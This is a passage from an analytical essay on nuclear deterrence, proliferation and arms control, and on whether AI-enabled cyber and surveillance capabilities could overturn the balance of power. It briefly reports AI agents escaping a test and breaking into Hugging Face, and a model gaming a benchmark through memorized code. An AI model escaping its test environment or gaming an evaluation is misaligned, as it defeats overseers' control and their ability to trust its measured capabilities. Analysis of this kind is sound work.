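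Pimpale replies that much of what these companies pay for parts covers their suppliers' research and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. That could bring the savings closer to his estimate, but mass production would spread the same costs over more units even without AI, so any country that built in large numbers would get some of the benefit.

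Space-based interceptors start from a much worse ratio of defensive to offensive cost. By CBO's figures, making them ten times cheaper would still leave the ratio at about 37 to one. But a defender that strikes first only has to stop the missiles that survive. If its strike destroys 95 percent of the rival's missiles, the rival must build 20 to have one more left to launch, and the ratio falls to about 1.85 to one, not counting the cost of the strike itself.

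Missile defense is the most important part of Pimpale's case, and it depends entirely on the strike. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale writes that missile defense makes the plan viable because some weapons will probably survive. If the attacker misses two submarines, a defense that would be too expensive against a full attack must stop perhaps 200 warheads or more.

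Pimpale thinks an attack without warning in peacetime has the best chance, because most weapons would be at known places and the attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need 15 or more to assess the warning and order a reply. His scenario relies on much the same assumptions as the 2006 model, and if Russia or China worried about such an attack, it could keep more launchers and submarines on patrol.

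### Finding everything at once

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued the opposite on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They think AI will help with each of these tasks, but that states probably still won't be able to combine them into a disarming strike.

Radar works poorly underwater, so submarine hunters depend mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. To disarm a rival, a country would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean and find every submarine on patrol at the same moment, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Pimpale answers that radar satellites can detect the wakes submarines leave on the surface under certain conditions, and that lasers may detect a submarine within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather. But he thinks these methods would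 give only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to do the tracking.

Winter-Levy doubts that drones could track missile submarines soon, because most can't operate for long or communicate secretly over long distances. Chinese and Russian submarines can stay near home, where their navies can remove foreign sensors. Navies can also use decoys that play recordings of their submarines. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable retaliatory force for at least 20 years.

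Mobile launchers may be easier for AI to find, because armies have collected many pictures of them and computers are good at sorting images. But suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometers an hour and a satellite sees it 30 minutes before a warhead arrives. When the warhead arrives, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometers of where it was seen, an area of about 1,260 square kilometers. A 100-kiloton warhead can wreck a truck up to about three kilometers away, so the attacker would need about 44 warheads to cover the whole area.

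With only 15 minutes between the sighting and the explosion, 11 warheads would be enough. If the launcher drove twice as fast, the number would go back up to 44. Roads and mountains limit where a real truck can go, which helps the attacker. But cheap measures such as faster trucks, tunnels, decoys and nets over the road can undo much of what the attacker gains from an expensive satellite system, and none of them requires advanced AI.

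An attacker also cannot rehearse a full first strike. It can test one missile, but it cannot practice sinking every Russian submarine, and trying out malware on a rival's nuclear command system might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asked whether a president who heard that an AI system had found all of China's weapons would believe it. Some commanders might be able to retaliate even after their leaders were killed. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that situation, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if it happened.

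Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument depends on rivals noticing the danger and responding in time. They acknowledge that the Soviet Union was slow to quiet its submarines and that some improvements would be invisible. Thousands of new satellites would give Russia and China years of warning, but they might not know if better software had begun to find their launchers in pictures the United States was already collecting. If AI improved very quickly, the leading country might have a brief advantage before others reacted.

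Pimpale's argument depends on the leading country being further ahead in AI than the United States is now. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, and he estimates that building the necessary systems would take two to five years after a country gained a large enough lead. A rival only seven months behind would have similar engineering tools long before the satellites and interceptors were ready. He expects the lead to grow because stronger AI can help develop still stronger AI, but he also says research will eventually have to wait for people to run experiments.

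An attacker would have to find everything at once, which supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument, at least for Russia and China. This is less reassuring for a country such as North Korea, which has few weapons, no missile submarines on regular patrol and little territory to hide in, or for Britain, whose whole retaliatory force may be a single submarine at sea.

### Dangerous ways to stay safe

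A country can react to these fears before it knows whether they are justified. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 roundtable, suggests that AI-aided surveillance may make mobile missiles and submarines somewhat more vulnerable. It warns that governments might respond by planning to launch on warning or by letting officers in the field decide when to fire.

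Launching on warning protects missiles in silos because they leave before the enemy's warheads arrive. But in November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into the American warning computers, which then displayed a full Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing, and stood down. A country that left itself only a few minutes to decide would have less chance to make that check.

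Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein suggest in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that countries afraid of losing their deterrent might respond in a more extreme way, by building systems that launch automatically unless someone regularly cancels the order. Such systems would make a first strike less attractive, but a computer fault could start a war. Salib and Goldstein consider it unsettled whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people, could disable a nuclear arsenal. This is partly because the weapons use old technology and their owners do not connect them to public networks.

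### The end of New START

From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, usually limited their long-range weapons by agreement. The most recent treaty, New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and the two regularly exchanged data on their forces.

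Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreement to replace it.

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the Trump administration promised a "new era" of arms control involving several countries but by September had not engaged constructively with Russia or China. Kimball adds that the United States, Russia, and China are all trying to modernize their arsenals and fill what they see as gaps in their deterrents.

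China's new silos give American planners a reason to want more warheads. Aiming four at each of the 320 silos would take 1,280 of the 1,770 warheads that the United States has deployed, leaving 490 for Russia and all other targets. Wirtz described this problem when the American arsenal was much larger. Adding warheads would reduce it, but Russia would probably add some too, and China would have another reason to keep building.

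The fastest way to add warheads is to take them out of storage and put them on existing missiles. The 400 American land-based missiles carry one warhead each, and about half of them could carry up to three. To comply with the New START treaty, the Navy closed four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen them but barred the Navy from committing the money before March 2026. Reopening them all would make room for 56 more missiles, with up to eight warheads each.

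Adding warheads to land-based missiles would make them more tempting targets for a first strike. An attacker that uses two warheads to destroy a silo with one warhead inside has used more than it destroyed, but if the silo holds three, it has destroyed more than it used. Adding warheads to submarines at sea would not have this effect, because the attacker still could not find the submarines.

Russia can also add warheads to its missiles. It is replacing its SS-18s with another heavy missile, the Sarmat, which can carry ten or more warheads, though delays and failed tests have slowed the program. Analysts can count silos and submarines in satellite images, but not the warheads inside a missile. Without inspections, cautious planners in both countries have to plan for each missile carrying as many warheads as will fit.

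## Fissile material and why only states got the bomb

Nuclear weapons protect only the countries that have them, and in 2026 there are nine. The fifth condition, that rivals can acquire the weapons, has therefore held for few countries and for no private group. The main obstacle is getting the fissile material.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235 (U-235), the form that bombs need. Almost all the rest is U-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate two kinds of atom that differ in weight by a little more than 1 percent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it from uranium in a reactor and then extract it by remote control from dangerously radioactive fuel.

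### What the Manhattan Project paid for

By the end of 1945 the United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the atomic bomb. The costs below are from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, and the shares are from the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

| Site | Main work | Cost (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | $1,188 | 63% |
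| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | $390 | 21% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling bombs | $74 | 4% |

The workforce followed the same pattern. Los Alamos and its related sites barely show up in Wellerstein's chart of the project's employees (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2013), with a couple of thousand people at most. More than 10,000 people left the project as the war ended, many of them plant operators at Oak Ridge.

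These figures exaggerate what a later country would have to spend. In 1942 nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work, so the Army built three plants at Oak Ridge, each using a different one, and the two largest cost about half a billion dollars each. The figures also understate how hard the design work was, because Los Alamos had many of the world's best physicists. But Gordin notes that no country has since built a bomb faster than the United States, which took three and a half years, even though every later country knew from the start that a bomb could work.

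### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested whether a country without secret information could design a bomb. It gave the problem to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They worked from published sources but could use the laboratory's computers. The supervising committee communicated with them in writing so that members' facial expressions would not give anything away.

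In April 1967, after about three years of part-time work, the team was ready for a "hypothetical test" of its design. According to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025, Livermore judged the design credible. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, told the young physicists that their bomb would have been roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

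Nobody built the bomb, and a paper design leaves out much of the work. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of new American PhDs. He also thought that stolen blueprints would convey much less than people imagined, because building weapons takes skills learned by practice. But the team had advantages that the wartime scientists lacked, including 20 years of published research.

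The experiment's rules called for a weapon that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations" even if it built only a few. The report identified plutonium production as the major expense, estimating that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run. Even without adjusting for inflation, $60 million was only about 3 percent of what the Manhattan Project had spent. Nobody had built the plants, but the estimate suggested that a medium-sized country could afford them.

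### Controlling material instead of knowledge

Some American officials had decided by 1946 that controlling the material made more sense than controlling the knowledge. That January Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary of state, to study international control of atomic energy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

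The consultants decided that inspection alone could not work. A plant that makes fuel for power stations operates in much the same way as one that makes material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner intended. The consultants estimated that guarding against theft at a single large enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors. They doubted that capable people would want such a dreary job, or that inspectors who did no research could recognize new methods. Countries that suspected one another would also have a reason to start secret programs.

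Two facts made the consultants more hopeful. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so an authority that controlled all of it would not have to police the rest of science. Many useful activities, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine, also carried little risk. The consultants classed only a few activities as dangerous, mainly mining and enriching uranium, making plutonium and researching atomic explosives.

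The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own and run every activity it classed as dangerous. Any unauthorized mine or plant would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for, and other countries would have a clear, early warning. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no country would gain too great an advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

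Acheson's committee also estimated that revealing the information needed to discuss the plan might save a capable country at most one year of a five-year bomb program. People who want to regulate advanced AI through the chips it runs on have borrowed the plan's idea of controlling a scarce physical input.

Uranium turned out to be plentiful, so an authority would have had to watch more mines than the consultants expected. Their plan became the basis of Baruch's proposal, which the Soviet Union rejected.

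### The treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, left the plants that can make fissile material in national hands. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and they promised to negotiate toward disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology. About 190 countries have joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

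Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to account for nuclear material. Each country declares what it has, and inspectors weigh and sample the material to check the declaration. They also put seals on containers and leave cameras running. They normally check highly enriched uranium about once a month, because a country could turn it into a weapon quickly.

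This is close to the inspection system that Lilienthal's consultants rejected, but it has worked better than they predicted. No country is known to have made a bomb from material that inspectors were monitoring at the time. The system is weaker against secret plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Another weakness is that a member can leave the treaty on three months' notice.

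Export controls make it harder to buy equipment for a secret plant. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to sell nuclear equipment only under safeguards and to be especially careful with enrichment and plutonium technology.

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s. At the end of that decade there were seven, counting India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which had not acknowledged its weapons. Pakistan and North Korea later brought the number to nine. South Africa also built nuclear weapons but gave them up.

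The difficulty of making fissile material explains only part of the gap between the forecast and actual number of nuclear states, because many countries that could have made it decided not to build a bomb. In their 1946 article, Bethe and Seitz considered what it would take for Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland to build one. The first three did. Sweden and Switzerland studied the idea for years before dropping it, and Argentina built a secret enrichment plant but no bomb. Japan has plants that can enrich uranium and extract plutonium, and it owns more than 40 tons of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Europe. It has not built a bomb more because of public opinion and the American promise to defend it than because of any lack of industry.

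### Smaller plants and a black market

The consultants of 1946 warned that the huge size of the Oak Ridge plants was "not a law of nature." The gas centrifuge soon proved them right. A centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier U-238 drifts toward the wall, leaving the gas near the middle a little richer in U-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects thousands of them. Such a plant needs roughly one-fiftieth of the electricity that the older gas diffusion method used for the same work, and it can fit inside an ordinary industrial building or a tunnel.

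A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a company that supplied a European enrichment project. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies and could make uranium for bombs by the 1980s. Khan and his associates then sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its program that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

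Libya bought thousands of parts and a bomb design from Khan but assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges. Iran, another customer, bought its first designs and parts in 1987 but did not run centrifuges in large numbers until 2007. Buying the technology saved years of research, but a country still needed trained engineers and a government willing to support them for a decade or two.

The physicist Scott Kemp has argued that many countries could build simple centrifuges without foreign help. If he is right, export controls can delay a determined government but not stop it. Centrifuges have made it much easier for a state to hide its work, but a small group would still need thousands of precise machines, tons of uranium and years without interruption.

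### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In the crisis that followed, Clinton considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze the reactor and its plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

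The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. It then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods that the inspectors had been watching. Because of the inspections, other countries knew within weeks what was happening, but no government was willing to start a war to stop it. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

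In 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a hall at Yongbyon that its officials said contained 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea had equipped the hall without outsiders realizing what was inside, even though Yongbyon was one of the most closely watched places in the world.

### Iran

Iran remained in the treaty and denied that it wanted a bomb, but it built much of its program in secret. An Iranian exile group revealed its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed a second one, inside a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, the level used in power stations, and to keep only a small stock. President Trump withdrew from that agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 percent. Bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

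Uranium enriched to 60 percent U-235 is close to 90 percent because most of the other atoms have already been removed. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are U-235. If a plant keeps all seven, it must remove about 809 of the other atoms to reach 3.67 percent, another 179 to reach 60 percent, and only about four more to reach 90 percent. Real plants lose some of the U-235, but the proportions are similar.

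On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and American aircraft joined in on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants. Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. His estimate matches the agency's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms of U-235 per bomb, since the stock contained about 265 kilograms of U-235.

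Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. It agreed to new inspection arrangements in Cairo that September but canceled them in November, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear sites. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the two sides have not reached a settlement.

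On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any action by the council. When the board last reported Iran, in 2006, the council ordered the country to stop some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions.

By 13 November inspectors still could not say where the 440.9 kilograms were or what had happened to another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Inspectors call this a loss of "continuity of knowledge." Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?* explains that the longer inspectors go without checking the material, the less they can trust the records of it.

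Grossi said in June that most people believed the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan, where Iran had declared another enrichment plant. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. They have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026).

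Since February inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power station. In November Iran, Russia and China said that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended, while the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that Iran had no right to suspend them (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). On 26 November Trump said that the United States would "absolutely hit" Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, if it resumed its strikes, although he had seen no real activity there. Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying proposals between the American and Iranian governments, according to Rai (*US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*, 2026).

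The bombing destroyed the plants that outsiders could see and probably delayed an Iranian bomb. It also ended the inspections that showed where the uranium was, which had taken place almost daily before June 2025. If Iran still has the material, it has already done more than 99 percent of the enrichment needed for a bomb, and a small hidden plant could finish the rest.

Iran was an easier target than North Korea, which had Seoul within range of its artillery. Iran had to fire missiles over a long distance at Israel, which had good defenses and had already damaged Iran's air defenses and its allies in Lebanon. North Korea also left the treaty and built its bomb within a few years, while Iran stayed close to having one for years without building it. Other governments could conclude that it is safer to finish a bomb quickly, or that trying to build one invites an attack, and the evidence fits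 both conclusions.

### Groups that tried

Two private groups are known to have seriously tried to get nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had at least several hundred million dollars and members with scientific training. It bought a sheep station in Western Australia, apparently to mine uranium, and looked for weapons in Russia, but got neither uranium nor a weapon. The cult could make sarin, a nerve gas, from chemicals it bought, and in March 1995 it used the gas to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway.

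Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s, according to a former member who testified in an American court. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden discussed nuclear weapons in Afghanistan with two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists. There is no good evidence that the group ever had a workable design or enough material for a bomb.

A group that cannot make fissile material would have to steal it, buy it or get it from a government, and that government would risk being traced and destroyed in return. Fissile material has been stolen before. In December 1994 Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague, one of the largest seizures after the Soviet Union collapsed. In November 2007 armed men broke into Pelindaba, the South African site that stored uranium from the country's dismantled bombs, and shot an employee before escaping. They did not reach the uranium,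 and nobody has established whether they wanted it.

Selden, one of the Livermore physicists, later said it was "certainly possible" for a terrorist group to develop a bomb if it had great technical skill and a lot of money. There have been only two serious attempts, too few to prove him wrong, but their failure suggests that guarding fissile material matters more than keeping the physics secret. Governments have made some progress in securing the material. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium has fallen from about 50 in the early 1990s to 22.

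### The gap between those with the bomb and everyone else

The nine nuclear states have nearly half of the world's people. The bomb has made these states more equal to one another, at least when their survival is at stake. Iran has more than three times North Korea's population and a much larger economy, but it has no bomb, and the United States and Israel attacked it twice within nine months.

Opponents without the bomb have still outlasted nuclear states in war, including the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Many countries without the bomb also benefit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty because their neighbors don't have the bomb either. But even a rich or populous country without the bomb cannot threaten a nuclear state with comparable harm.

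Alliances give some countries part of that protection. The United States has promised to defend about 30 countries that have no nuclear weapons, including most of NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia. It keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in Europe, and allied aircraft would carry some of them if an American president released them. American officials have also used these promises to prevent the spread of the bomb. In the 1970s they pressed South Korea to abandon a secret plutonium program by warning that it could lose American support.

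A country that relies on an ally's bomb cannot decide for itself whether to use it. In recent polls, about 70 percent of South Koreans have supported building a national nuclear force, although American troops are stationed in their country. Ukraine has neither its own bomb nor an ally that has promised to fight for it.

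## Whether AI would equalize power as the bomb did

The bomb made states more equal because it met five conditions, and weapons built with AI may not meet them. Many people expect the country that leads in AI to dominate the others, just as some Americans in 1945 expected the bomb to make the United States dominant. The United States leads in AI, with China not far behind. The firmest evidence about AI weapons comes from cyberattacks, because researchers have measured how well AI models carry them out. More powerful possibilities, such as engineered diseases or sensors that find every submarine, are still mostly speculation.

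The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker who already has access to one part of the network must complete 32 steps to take over the rest, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished in 3 of 10, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

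### Whether defenses can recover

A Hiroshima-type bomb would still destroy the center of a city today. A cyberattack usually relies on a particular flaw in a program, and it stops working once the maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix. One fix can protect millions of computers, while a missile interceptor can stop at most one warhead.

AI can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 13 large American companies, and a later paper compared them with 267 Chinese technology companies that could not get it. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, the 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws. In a probably fairer comparison, with 26 large companies from outside China, the gain was about 40 percent.

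Attackers can exploit the delay between the publication of a fix and its installation. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that encode what it has learned. It turned fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers used a smaller version of the model to build an attack on Chrome from public information for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

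In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many serious software flaws that people began calling it "Black October." *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that emergency responders were strained. One pair of flaws affected PHP, a programming language behind roughly 69 percent of websites. The maintainers had a fix, but some systems will remain vulnerable for months or years, according to *php2shell* by the security firm Hacktron. By 26 October there was still no convincing public evidence of large-scale attacks. Each website needed its own version of the attack, and criminals often have trouble turning stolen data into money.

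Cyber defense therefore looks difficult and expensive but far from hopeless. UK AISI's simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results cannot show how a model would do against a well-protected target.

Condition 1, that defenses cannot stop enough weapons, made states more equal because even the stronger side could not protect itself. But a country that leads in AI might fix its own software while its rivals are still vulnerable. The 13 companies' early access to Mythos Preview gave them a small advantage of this kind.

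Open-weight models reduce that advantage because anyone can also use them for defense. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used open models to defend itself because it could not get access to sufficiently capable closed ones, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

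### How much capability is enough

A country that can deliver eight warheads gains little by building thousands more. In cyberattacks, the value of a better AI model depends on the target.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 took over a simulated network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in 6 and 7. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a one in ten chance of success needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker with a seven in ten chance needs two.

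More attempts can therefore make up for a worse model if nobody notices the failures, and attempts are cheap. Mediafax reports that the testing company Vals found one attempt cost $2 to $3 with an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with a restricted OpenAI model. Across two simulated networks, DeepSeek's model achieved 73 percent of the objectives and OpenAI's 81 percent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's, and DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's 27.

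More attempts do not help a model that cannot do the task. CAISI tested models on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best closed models gained full control through an average of 20 of them, and Kimi K3 through none. Hacktron gave five models a working PHP attack and asked them to adapt it to a different website. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The three open models all failed, although one of them, GLM-5.3, worked for more than 20 hours. This is only one task, but it suggests that a better model keeps its advantage against a hard target.

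A successful cyberattack also does much less damage than a nuclear warhead. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and it was back within hours. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and caused perhaps $10 billion in damage. Ten such attacks would be costly, but they would frighten a government much less than losing ten cities. On present evidence, cyberattacks do not meet condition 2, that a few arriving weapons are enough.

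Other AI-assisted weapons might meet that condition. A single release of an engineered disease could kill enormous numbers of people, though it might also spread to the attacker's own country. But drones would probably favor the stronger side. If they mostly fight other drones, Lanchester's square law applies again, and the country with more factories and chips wins.

### What the weaker side could retaliate with

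A state that is behind in AI may already have a way to retaliate, because nine states, including Russia and China, have nuclear weapons. AI might eventually help an attacker find submarines and missile trucks. But as long as enough of them can survive an attack, there are limits to what the state leading in AI can demand.

Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on its most important interests. Goldstein and Salib agree that the country leading in AI would not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, but they expect it to do much better in proxy wars, where neither side's survival is at stake. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

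Countries without nuclear weapons would need some other way to retaliate, and cyberweapons are a poor substitute. A rival can disable a cyberweapon by fixing the flaw it uses, without attacking its owner or even knowing the weapon exists. The data centers that run AI models are large and cannot move, so they are easier to find than submarines. A country could hide copies of its models on ordinary storage drives, but it would still need chips to run them. Condition 3, that some weapons survive a first strike, is therefore hard to meet with AI alone.

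### Seeing a capability and tracing an attack

American planes carrying air filters detected the first Soviet nuclear test within days. AI will probably have no equivalent of those filters, according to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute. AI improves gradually, so experts may recognize a major advance only some time after it happens. Mythos Preview went from succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts to 6 of 10 between two versions of the same model, without a new release to alert outsiders.

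Public tests can also misrepresent a model's ability. In a test by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws researchers had put into open-source programs. It had seen much of the code in training, and code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A rival reading the scores could easily overestimate how well the model finds unfamiliar flaws.

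Revealing a cyberweapon to deter a rival would show the rival what to fix. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities, which can work as a threat, from covert ones, which are useful only while secret. Pimpale thinks covert capabilities tend to cause more harm because their owner must use them to benefit. Nuclear weapons are a public capability, and a rival that learns about a submarine force still cannot do much about it. Cyberweapons are mostly covert, so they do badly on condition 4, that the opponent knows what it faces.

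It is also hard to tell who carried out a cyberattack. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a defense ministry during a crisis, its officials might have spent that week suspecting a foreign government.

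OpenAI could trace the attack because the agents were running on its own systems. Identifying an open-weight model would reveal much less about who carried out an attack, because anyone can run it. Investigators of a nuclear explosion would face a similar difficulty if somebody stole the material, but few places have fissile material, while thousands of people may have downloaded a model.

### How quickly followers catch up

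The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 49 months after the American test of July 1945. Developers have caught up much faster in cyberattacks.

| Capability | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Full hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
| Finishing UK AISI's simulated attack | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2026 | Weeks |
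| The same, with an open-weight model | Anthropic, April 2026 | Moonshot AI, July 2026 | About 3 months |
| Attacking Chrome about as well as Mythos Preview | Anthropic, April 2026 | Z.ai, August 2026 | About 4 months |
| Completing some of Irregular's attack scenarios | OpenAI, December 2025 | Z.ai, August 2026 | About 8 months |

The date given for each AI model is when its developer announced or released it. Anthropic ran the Chrome comparison, in which GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

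Broader measures also put the gap in months. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a newer estimate from the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of half a year earlier. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so a follower may be further behind a leader's best model than these estimates suggest.

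Condition 5, that rivals can acquire the weapons, therefore holds more strongly for AI than for the bomb, and it holds for private groups too. But a follower gains less by catching up in AI. The Soviet bomb of 1949 could have destroyed a city however good American bombs had become. By the time a follower has a model as good as the leader's was six months earlier, the owners of many targets will have used those months to fix the flaws it can find.

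### Chips compared with fissile material

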